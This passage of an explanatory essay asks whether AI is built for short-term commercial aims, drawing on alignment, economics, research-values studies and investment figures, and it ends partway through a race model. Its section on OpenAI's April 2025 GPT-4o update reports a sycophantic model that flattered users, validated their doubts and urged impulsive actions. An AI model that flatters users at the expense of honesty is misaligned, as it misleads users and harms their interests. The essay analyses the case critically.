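# Why AI has been developed for short-term commercial aims, and what a long-term goal for advanced AI would have to specify

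## The argument and four meanings of an AI goal

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that require intelligence in people, such as using language or planning. Private companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now build the most capable systems and fund the work from sales and investment. Some critics argue that these companies decide what to build based on near-term performance and profit, and that nobody has stated what advanced AI is ultimately for.

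Discussions of advanced AI use several overlapping terms. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns only effects, so a system could meet it without matching people at everything. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, prefer the term for that reason. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. The critics' argument depends only on AI being transformative, because the purpose of a technology that remakes economies matters whether or not it surpasses human intelligence.

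By autumn 2026 the leading systems were doing skilled technical work and improving fast. In April Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos because, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The closest outside look at the pace of improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80%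 of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate is uncertain because it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The figure also covers mainly tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it measures progress towards aims that somebody has already specified.

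### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The aims that now steer AI are near-term and commercial.
2. Such aims do not reliably serve humanity over the long run.
3. Transformative AI therefore needs an explicit long-term goal.
4. People should decide that goal collectively, through some procedure that turns many views into one decision.

Each premise can be accepted or denied separately. An aim can also be near-term or commercial without being both. A firm that spends for ten years before it earns anything has a long-term commercial aim, while a researcher trying to improve next month's test score may have no interest in money.

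Someone can also accept that profit steers the industry but deny that humanity is worse off for it, arguing that companies mostly earn money by selling people things they want. The "therefore" in the third premise needs separate support. If present aims serve people badly, something should change, but laws against particular harms might be enough, and they would not require anyone to settle what AI is for. A critic who concludes that AI needs a stated goal has to show that the goal would do something specific rules cannot.

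People who agree that AI needs a goal may still disagree about who should write it, since a panel of experts could do so without consulting anyone. The case for collective choice also does not depend on the complaint about profit, because someone who thought AI companies were entirely public-spirited might still object to their choosing a direction for everyone else.

### Where the argument comes from

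López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, state the complaint about purpose most directly. They see in AI development "a notable lack of a collective goal" and, as a result, a lack of global coordination. In their account, national interests often set research agendas, so countries and institutions duplicate one another's work. Money that could go to climate change, poverty or public health goes to local or commercial ends, and rivalry in markets and weapons tempts competitors to drop ethical limits. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also write that AI has spread without enough thought about why it is needed and where it should apply. They want research and regulation to follow long-term societal goals, perhaps under a new international body like the United Nations or the World Health Organization.

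This is thin evidence for the first premise. The passage on the missing goal names fields in which countries duplicate effort, such as defence and healthcare, but it gives no figures for how research money is divided between commercial and public ends. In it, governments share the blame with companies, so it supports a claim about narrow interests in general better than one about profit in particular.

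Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, made the commercial claim more bluntly. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes an interview in which he said that for the owners of the companies "what's driving the research is short-term profits". Researchers, he said, work on problems that arouse their curiosity, such as how to make a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, and do not start from a question about the future of humanity. In his account, neither group looks far ahead, but only the owners' motive is commercial. Hinton knows the industry from inside, which gives his testimony some weight, but it is still one person's reading of other people's motives. Records of what companies spend, reward and release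 would be a better test.

Hinton's fear is also the opposite of the one López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente express in their 2024 paper. They worry that scattered effort will keep AI from ever becoming transformative, and they list excessive regulation and aversion to risk among the other obstacles. Hinton worries about what happens if the effort succeeds, and he estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists. As Rogelberg describes it, he proposes building something like a maternal instinct into AI models so that they treat weaker humans with sympathy. This proposal concerns how to design the systems and involves no public decision about their purpose, so Hinton's remarks support the first half of the argument but give very little support to the second.

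People wanted a stated goal for AI before either source was written. In 2017 participants at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. The first was that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". For a series of articles on the principles published by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked several researchers and philosophers about the wording. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, agreed that AI needed a specific positive goal but objected that "beneficial" had no clear meaning, since it means different things to different people and one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word for nearly the same reason, because anyone who uses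 it must then say who benefits and what takes priority. The principle answers neither question, so two people with incompatible plans for AI could both sign it, though it does rule out indifference to consequences, which was worth doing in 2017.

### Four things called the goal of AI

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which people apply to four different things.

A *system objective* is what developers train or instruct a particular system to achieve. For example, the objective of the software that chooses posts for a social network's users may be to maximise engagement, measured by clicks, comments and time spent.

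A *developer's aim* is what the organisation wants from building the system. The company that runs the network may want advertising revenue, and it values engagement because engaged users see more advertisements.

A research field can have a *guiding aim* that directs work across many organisations. Getting computers to recognise objects in images, one of Hinton's examples, was such an aim, and AGI is now one for several laboratories.

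Finally, a society can have a *purpose for the technology*, which is what its members collectively want AI to do for them, such as cutting poverty. The long-term goal in the critics' argument is of this kind. It is a statement of what advanced AI is for that could guide choices over decades on behalf of all humanity.

The complaint that "AI has no goal" is a serious claim only when it refers to a society's purpose. It is false of AI systems, because developers give every system they train an objective, and it is false of companies, many of which publish a mission. A defender of the industry who responds by citing a company's mission therefore doesn't address the claim about society. Critics can make a similar mistake when they treat one product's narrow objective as proof that its maker has no wider aim.

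Goals also differ in why people want them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and describes hierarchies in which lower-level goals contribute to higher ones. Philosophers call a goal *instrumental* when someone wants it for what it brings and *final* when someone wants it for its own sake. Engagement is instrumental to revenue, revenue may be instrumental to further research, and research may be instrumental to more capable models. Almost everyone would call greater capability instrumental too, because a more capable model is good only for what people do with it. The critics are asking what final goal all of these serve.

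The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the top can stay empty so long as people keep control of the machines. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count a group that cannot come together to choose goals as having lost control. By that definition, a society could own perfectly obedient machines and still not be in control because it had never settled what it wanted from them. The definition is contestable, however. Someone who cares only about preventing an AI takeover does not need it, and a society may prefer to leave most goals to its individual members.

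### Serving the operator and serving everyone else

The second premise depends on a gap between what a developer wants and what is good for other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes this gap by distinguishing two kinds of alignment, or agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects third parties, and *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

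Direct alignment requires the operator to work out what it wants, convey this to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions. All three steps can succeed while the system harms other people. In one of the paper's examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, finds out that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system achieved the goal Mark gave it, so this is a failure of social alignment. In a second version of the example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. That is a failure of direct alignment, because the objective he chose was narrower than what he cared about. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, so an outsider cannot tell from a harmful product alone whether its maker has bad aims or merely gave it a bad objective. Better engineering would help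 the dismayed Mark, but the indifferent one has no reason to use it.

Economists use the term *externalities* for benefits or harms that fall on people outside a transaction and so do not enter the firm's profit. Externalities can make the two kinds of alignment lead to different decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update to the recommender benefits the company by 10 units and harms everyone else by 25 in total. An operator that counts only its own gain releases the update. Korinek and Balwit discuss a utilitarian welfare function, which scores each option by adding up the well-being of all members of society with equal weight. The update's score is 10 − 25 = −15, so society would reject it.

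Externalities can also be good, in which case the failure is that useful things go unbuilt. A tool for scientific discovery might cost 12 units to develop, earn its developer 10 and benefit everyone else by 100. Society would gain a net 98, but the developer would lose 2, so one guided by profit would not build it. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente make this kind of complaint about neglected global problems.

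This does not make commercial aims harmful in themselves. When two AI companies compete, each gains customers at the other's expense, but Korinek and Balwit still count their systems as aligned with society if the competition benefits consumers and stays within the law. Profit and the public good diverge when prices don't reflect large effects, and how often that happens in AI is an empirical question. The distinction therefore supports the second premise, that such aims do not *reliably* serve humanity, but not the stronger claim that they never do.

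Replacing the profit motive with goodwill would not fully solve the problem either. Korinek and Balwit write that a perfectly altruistic operator could, in principle, close the gap by adopting society's preferences as its own. But if the operator misread those preferences, or if they later changed, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", and the risk is greatest where no democratic process exists to correct the error. This argument for collective choice would hold even if no AI company sought a profit.

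## What AI developers optimise for: the evidence

The first premise of the critics' argument is that the aims guiding AI development are both short-term and commercial. An aim counts as short-term if the people pursuing it expect to know within about a year whether they have succeeded, and long-term if they are prepared to wait several years. It counts as commercial if success means revenue or a stronger position in a market. These two distinctions give four combinations, and AI development has examples of each.

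| | Commercial aim | Non-commercial aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | A company changes its chatbot so that more people like it and come back | Curious researchers try to beat the best score on a standard test |
| **Long horizon** | Companies build data centres that will take years to pay for themselves | DeepMind gives biologists free use of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

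The premise is about which aims steer the field, and one case per cell proves little about that. The answer depends on how common each kind of aim is and how much money and computing power goes towards it.

### What influential research papers prize

Researchers usually explain in their papers why the work was worth doing, which leaves a written record of their aims. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They chose the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and recorded every quality presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.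 They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society, noted any mention of possible harm, and recorded who employed and funded the researchers.

Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, and usually meant a better score than earlier work on some dataset. Generalization, or working well on new data and tasks, came next at 89%, followed by building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Efficiency mostly meant being able to handle larger models or datasets, and it included needing few resources in only 15% of the papers where it appeared. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the coders were looking for ethical values.

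The papers also rarely explained how their work would meet a societal need: 68% named no such need, 17% named one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11% gave a partial explanation and 4% a rigorous one. The 98% that did not mention possible harm included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in them.

The figures on societal need and harm are more reliable than those on values. Pairs of coders worked independently on 40% of the papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.60 for societal need, 0.79 for harm, and only 0.45 for the values in each paper. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so the sample doesn't represent the field as a whole. Silence about society is also weak evidence of indifference, because conference papers are short and written to persuade technical reviewers.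 The study does show that the field's most cited authors mostly chose to advertise the kind of success that a single project can deliver.

That success was not necessarily commercial, although company ties did grow. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, and the share with any company tie, through authors or funding, rose from 45% to 79%. Birhane and colleagues call the values they found consistent with corporate influence, but their figures suggest that companies did not create the emphasis on performance. More than half of the 2008–09 papers and a fifth of the later ones had no company tie, yet only four papers in the whole sample did not value performance. Nearly all the authors without company ties must therefore have valued it too. This fits Geoffrey Hinton's remark, in the interview that Rogelberg reports, that researchers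 pursue small technical goals out of curiosity.

The newest papers in that sample date from 2019. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, two of which concerned ethics and society, and then compiled word lists to detect the same values automatically. Abstracts in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images, stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, which is broadly consistent with the earlier paper. Across the AI subfields, authors gave seven values more emphasis over the decade. Automatic labelling made the larger sample possible, but it misses values that authors express subtly, as Birhane and colleagues found when they tried it. The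 data also end in the year ChatGPT was released, so they don't cover research published since then.

Company influence looks much smaller outside the most cited papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and that public and non-profit institutions were the main supporters. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds at least one industry author on 27.65% of language processing papers. By contrast, 66% of the highly cited papers of 2018–19 had a tie to a large technology company. The measures differ, since a tie can be an author's job as well as a grant, but the wide gap suggests that companies have the most influence on the work that other researchers follow.

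Conference papers may also be becoming weaker evidence of what companies want. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Over the whole period, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and since 2018 company papers have tended to document their experiments more fully than academic ones. This is partly a gain in openness, but Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now hold back the work closest to their products and publish what no longer gives them an edge, in which case the most important decisions no longer appear in the literature.

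### Who builds the leading models

The count of finished models is far more lopsided than the count of papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses a list of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities built five together, and universities produced one alone. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI picks models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list does not cover every model, but no plausible change in the criteria would put universities ahead.

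Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size or the amount of training data for several of the largest systems. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on what a company chooses to disclose about what it trained its model to do.

These figures show who makes the decisions, but not why. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) says that commercial interest is the main guide for widely used technologies in market economies, as it was for cars and computer chips. It adds that current investment in AI is roughly comparable in size to the Manhattan Project and the Moon programme, but that private industry is paying for AI, whereas the American government paid for both of those. People from large technology companies helped write the paper, so this is partly an admission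 by insiders. However, the argument rests on analogy, and a company can fund work that earns it nothing. The better test is a case in which a company had to choose between a popular product and a good one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The company later published an unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

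Before releasing a model, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

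For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

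The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them identified the problem as sycophancy and no standard pre-release test measured it. The existing tests gave good results, and a trial with a small number of users, which compared ratings and patterns of use, seemed to show that people liked the new version. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

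The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

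This is about as strong as evidence of a short horizon from a single case can be. A click of approval records how someone feels about an answer at that moment, and OpenAI used such reactions to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. The evidence for a commercial motive is less direct. Neither account mentions revenue, and a charity that ran a chatbot might also ask its users whether they liked the answers. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company seems to have trained for something narrower than what it wanted, like the developer in Korinek and Balwit's example who is dismayed by the effects of his own software. The quick withdrawal supports this reading, though a company worried only about its reputation would have done the same. Both accounts also come from OpenAI, which has reason to attribute the problem to poor measurement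 rather than to its motives.

### Usage targets and advertising

The commercial link is clearer in usage targets. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had set a goal, in an internal memo, of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This target is commercial, because more daily users strengthen the company's market position, and short-term, because staff find out within weeks whether they have met it.

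OpenAI then announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on the free version and on its cheapest subscription. It said that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Both that statement and the report of the memo can be true, since a count of daily users measures how many people return, not how long they stay. Anthropic said in February that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of advertisements, so a large developer can decline to run them, at least for a while.

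Advertising gives a company a direct financial reason to want more conversations, whereas extra use by a subscriber who pays a fixed fee mainly adds cost. Social networks optimised for engagement under the same incentive. None of this proves that advertising has changed how any company trains its models. Evidence that chatbots were also being optimised for engagement would have to come from inside the companies, such as how much weight training gives to whether users return.

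### Spending that pays off years later

AI companies' investments show that they do not think only of the short term. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the annualised revenue of about $20 billion that he expected OpenAI to reach by the end of 2025, and the company was still making a loss. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a lower figure of roughly $600 billion by 2030. A firm that cared only about its next few quarters would not adopt even the lower plan, because its investors would have to wait years for a return.

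Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason to distrust AI developers' stated plans. He uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so vague and distant that nobody can check them now, and he argues that such promises about AGI keep attention and investment flowing. Venture capital suits these promises because it backs companies that have no immediate profit in the hope of rapid growth. On this view, talk of the distant future helps companies raise money now. An investor can also gain long before the company earns anything, by selling shares whose price has risen.

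The argument is theoretical and draws on public statements by people who promote AGI, so it cannot show how much of the industry's planning is sincere. The infrastructure that companies have built suggests that a good deal of it is. According to Stanford HAI, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the power capacity of AI data centres has reached 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Hype alone would not have produced this capacity, but part of it serves customers today, so not all of the spending is aimed at the 2030s.

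Such spending is still commercial, and a company that plans years ahead in one area can still think short-term in another. In 2025, one team at OpenAI was planning power supplies for 2030 while another was deciding whether to release an update based on that week's user ratings.

### AlphaFold and other work for the public

The best-known long-term project without an obvious commercial aim came from a company. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, spent several years on AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists can take months or years to determine one shape by experiment. DeepMind released the code in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database that held more than 200 million predicted structures by 2022. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the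 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold is a counterexample to the idea that companies build only what they can sell soon, but it was not purely charitable. Google gained prestige from it, and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021 to discover drugs, helped develop the next version, AlphaFold 3. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code. It released the code six months later but limited use of the trained model to non-commercial research. The project became more commercial as its value to the drug industry became clear, and outsiders had no say in the change.

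Many people outside the companies want to use AI for social good, but few of their efforts have reached the people they are meant to help. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviews 112 papers on using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for social good. Only 28 of the papers report any real-world test, and just five of those describe a system in use in the field. Most of the other 84 are conceptual or report only simulations. This is common in early research, and releasing an untested system to vulnerable people could hurt them. Even so, five field deployments are very few compared with the 87 notable models that came from industry in a single year.

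### How much of the first premise holds

The evidence that AI development has commercial aims is stronger than the evidence that those aims are short-term. Companies build nearly all the leading models, and they seek a commercial return both on products that they judge within weeks and on data centres that they plan over many years. AlphaFold shows that they can pursue other aims, but it depended on a rich owner's consent, and it is hard to find another example of the same size.

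"Short-term" describes some of AI development, but not how the largest developers invest. It describes how OpenAI trained and released one important update. The reported usage target suggests that the update was not a complete exception, though both findings concern a single company. "Short-term" also describes the pursuit of better scores in influential research, but this was already the norm among authors with no company ties, so it cannot be blamed on the profit motive.

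It would be more accurate to say that leading AI systems are developed mainly for commercial aims, over horizons that run from days to a decade. Critics should therefore ask for more than patience from investors. AI companies already have some of the most patient investors in the world, and a company that waits ten years for its profit may still leave out the same people as one that wants it next quarter.

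## Why companies choose near-term and commercial aims

A company can turn down a project that would do a lot of good even if nobody there is greedy or short-sighted. Economists offer four explanations. A firm captures only part of the benefit it creates, so it undervalues work that mostly helps other people. Investors value money less the later it arrives. Staff concentrate on results that their employer can measure. And a firm that holds back may lose its place to a rival. New managers would face the same pressures.

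### Two projects compared

To compare sums that arrive at different times, investors convert each into its *present value*, the amount they would accept today instead. For a benefit V that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r,

PV = V / (1 + r)ᵗ

At an annual discount rate of 15%, a payment of 100 is worth 87 today if it comes in one year and 6 if it comes in twenty.

Suppose a firm can fund one of two projects that cost the same. Project A, perhaps a better writing assistant, is worth 100 to society in year 2, and the firm captures 40% of that through subscriptions. Project B, perhaps basic research on the early signs of disease, is worth 1,000 in year 20, but the firm captures only 2% because most of the benefit is knowledge that anyone can use. The firm therefore expects 40 from A and 20 from B, which are worth 30.2 and 1.2 today when discounted at 15% a year. If the full benefit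 to society is discounted at 2%, A is worth 96.1 and B is worth 673. The firm would choose A, which is worth about 25 times as much to it as B, even though B is worth seven times as much to society.

The firm differs from society in two ways here, and either one would be enough to make it choose A:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society: whole benefit, 2% rate | 96.1 | 673 | B |
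| Firm: partial capture, 15% rate | 30.2 | 1.2 | A |
| Partial capture alone, 2% rate | 38.4 | 13.5 | A |
| Steep discounting alone, whole benefit, 15% rate | 75.6 | 61.1 | A |

Capturing part of the value distorts a firm's choice only when the share differs between projects. A firm that captured 2% of the value of both projects and discounted at 2% would value A at 1.9 and B at 13.5, so it would choose B. A firm that captured all the value of both would switch from B to A only if its discount rate exceeded 13.6%.

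Impatience explains only part of the gap between 15% and 2%. Investors also ask for a high return because projects can fail, and society should count that risk too. But even if A were certain to work, society should prefer B as long as B had at least about a one-in-seven chance of success. The 2% is also an assumption, since philosophers disagree about whether to discount benefits to future people at all.

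Partial capture probably does more than impatience to explain why the largest AI companies choose near-term and commercial aims, because their investors already finance data centres for the 2030s. The third row of the table shows that a firm as patient as society would still choose A.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Economists find this bias hard to measure because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found a way to measure it in cancer research. Regulators usually require proof that a cancer drug lengthens patients' lives, so trials take longer when patients have longer to live. A private company funded a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for early-stage prostate cancer.

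Records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 show the same pattern. Researchers ran more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had returned, nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread to other organs, and about 6,000 for cancers still confined to one place. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. A rough adjustment for the years of life lost at each stage made little difference to this pattern.

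Budish and colleagues considered whether early cancers might get less research because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at cancers for which regulators accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that the wait for survival results was deterring researchers. Society also has reason to prefer quick results, so some tilt towards short trials could be sensible. But that would not explain why private companies favoured short trials significantly more strongly than public funders, who also favoured them. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly financed trials.

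Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth some $89 billion, because of long waits. The estimate depends on calculating what companies would have done if trials had been shorter, so it is less certain than the pattern itself.

The study cannot separate the effect of impatient investors from the effect of patents. A drug company normally files its patent before trials begin, and American protection lasts 20 years, so an 18-year trial leaves two years of protected sales. After that, most of the benefit goes to imitators and patients. AI companies depend less on patents and more on a technical lead that may last only months, which could strengthen the incentive to seek quick results. But most software does not need an 18-year trial. The evidence applies best to uses of AI whose benefits take years to appear, such as preventing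 disease or improving schooling, though it does not measure the size of the bias in those uses.

### When only some results are measurable

Benefits can go uncounted because they are hard to measure, as well as because they take a long time to arrive. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how this distorts work inside an organisation. If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks and pays a bonus for those, the employee gains by taking time from the others, and a larger bonus makes this worse. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has a reason to neglect students' curiosity, however much the school values it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

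OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o followed this pattern, because the company trusted its numbers over its expert testers' unease. The same theory helps explain why researchers without company ties also pursue benchmark scores, which reviewers can easily check. A charity or a government ministry could make the same mistake, so the theory explains narrow aims better than commercial ones.

Better measurement can also help. In the cancer trials, using a surrogate endpoint that could be measured earlier than survival led companies to study patients they would otherwise have neglected. Such an endpoint is useful only if it tracks survival, just as a user's rating is useful only if it tracks the user's interests. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want developers to run randomised trials before AI systems are widely used in high-stakes fields, and to monitor the systems after release for effects on outsiders.

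### Replacing workers or helping them

Partial capture and easy measurement also affect the kind of workplace AI that companies build. *Automation* replaces a worker in some task, and *augmentation* lets the worker do more. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that developers put too much effort into automation and too little into creating new tasks for people. They partly blame an American tax system that favours machines over labour and large technology companies whose business models need few workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that both kinds of AI can be valuable, but argues that engineers, managers and governments have excessive incentives to favour AI that imitates human workers, who then lose bargaining power.

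The most profitable choice for a firm can leave society worse off. In an invented example, a machine costs 45 and replaces a worker paid 50, so the firm gains 5. The worker finds another job at 35 and loses 15, which leaves society 10 worse off. The firm could instead buy a tool that costs 10 and raises the worker's output by 20. Society would gain 10, but if the worker got 8 of that as higher pay, the firm would keep only 2, so it buys the machine. The saving from the machine is also easier to forecast, because the firm already knows the worker's wage, while nobody yet knows what a newly invented task will earn.

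The example depends on the worker's next job being worse. If that job had paid 50, society would have gained the same 5 as the firm. Automation also lowers prices, which can increase the demand for work. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet the United States had 11 times as many of them in 2020 as in 1970. American farming lost jobs as it became more productive, because people did not buy much more food when it became cheaper. Whether companies automate too much therefore varies between industries and cannot be determined from theory alone.

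### What profit does well

A defender of the industry can accept all of this and still argue that companies profit mostly by serving people. Customers do not have to buy, and a company that makes something useless will lose them to one that makes something useful. Competition then lowers prices, so buyers get most of the gain.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology between 1948 and 2001. By that estimate, other people gained about $44 for every dollar that innovators kept. Budish and colleagues report that most estimates of the share captured by drug companies, which have unusually strong patents, are between 2% and 20%. A company that seeks only profit can therefore do a great deal for the public, and a commercial aim is not in itself proof of harm.

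The same estimate shows why markets leave useful projects undone. A firm that expects to keep 2.2% of the benefit will not spend $3 on a project worth $100 to society as a whole. Nordhaus's figure is an average over innovations that companies chose to make, so it excludes the ones they turned down and reflects little of the harm that prices leave out. AI may not follow the post-war pattern, since a few companies that controlled the most capable systems might keep a much larger share.

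Nordhaus's evidence therefore gives us strong reason to doubt that commercial aims are bad for humanity, but almost no reason to think they *reliably* serve it.

### A model of a race

Competition lowers prices, but it can also make caution expensive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It has four variables:

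- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which falls at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- All teams share a level of enmity *e*, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c − s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

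Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and its AI is now riskier in all of them, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

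s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Two teams choose complete safety.

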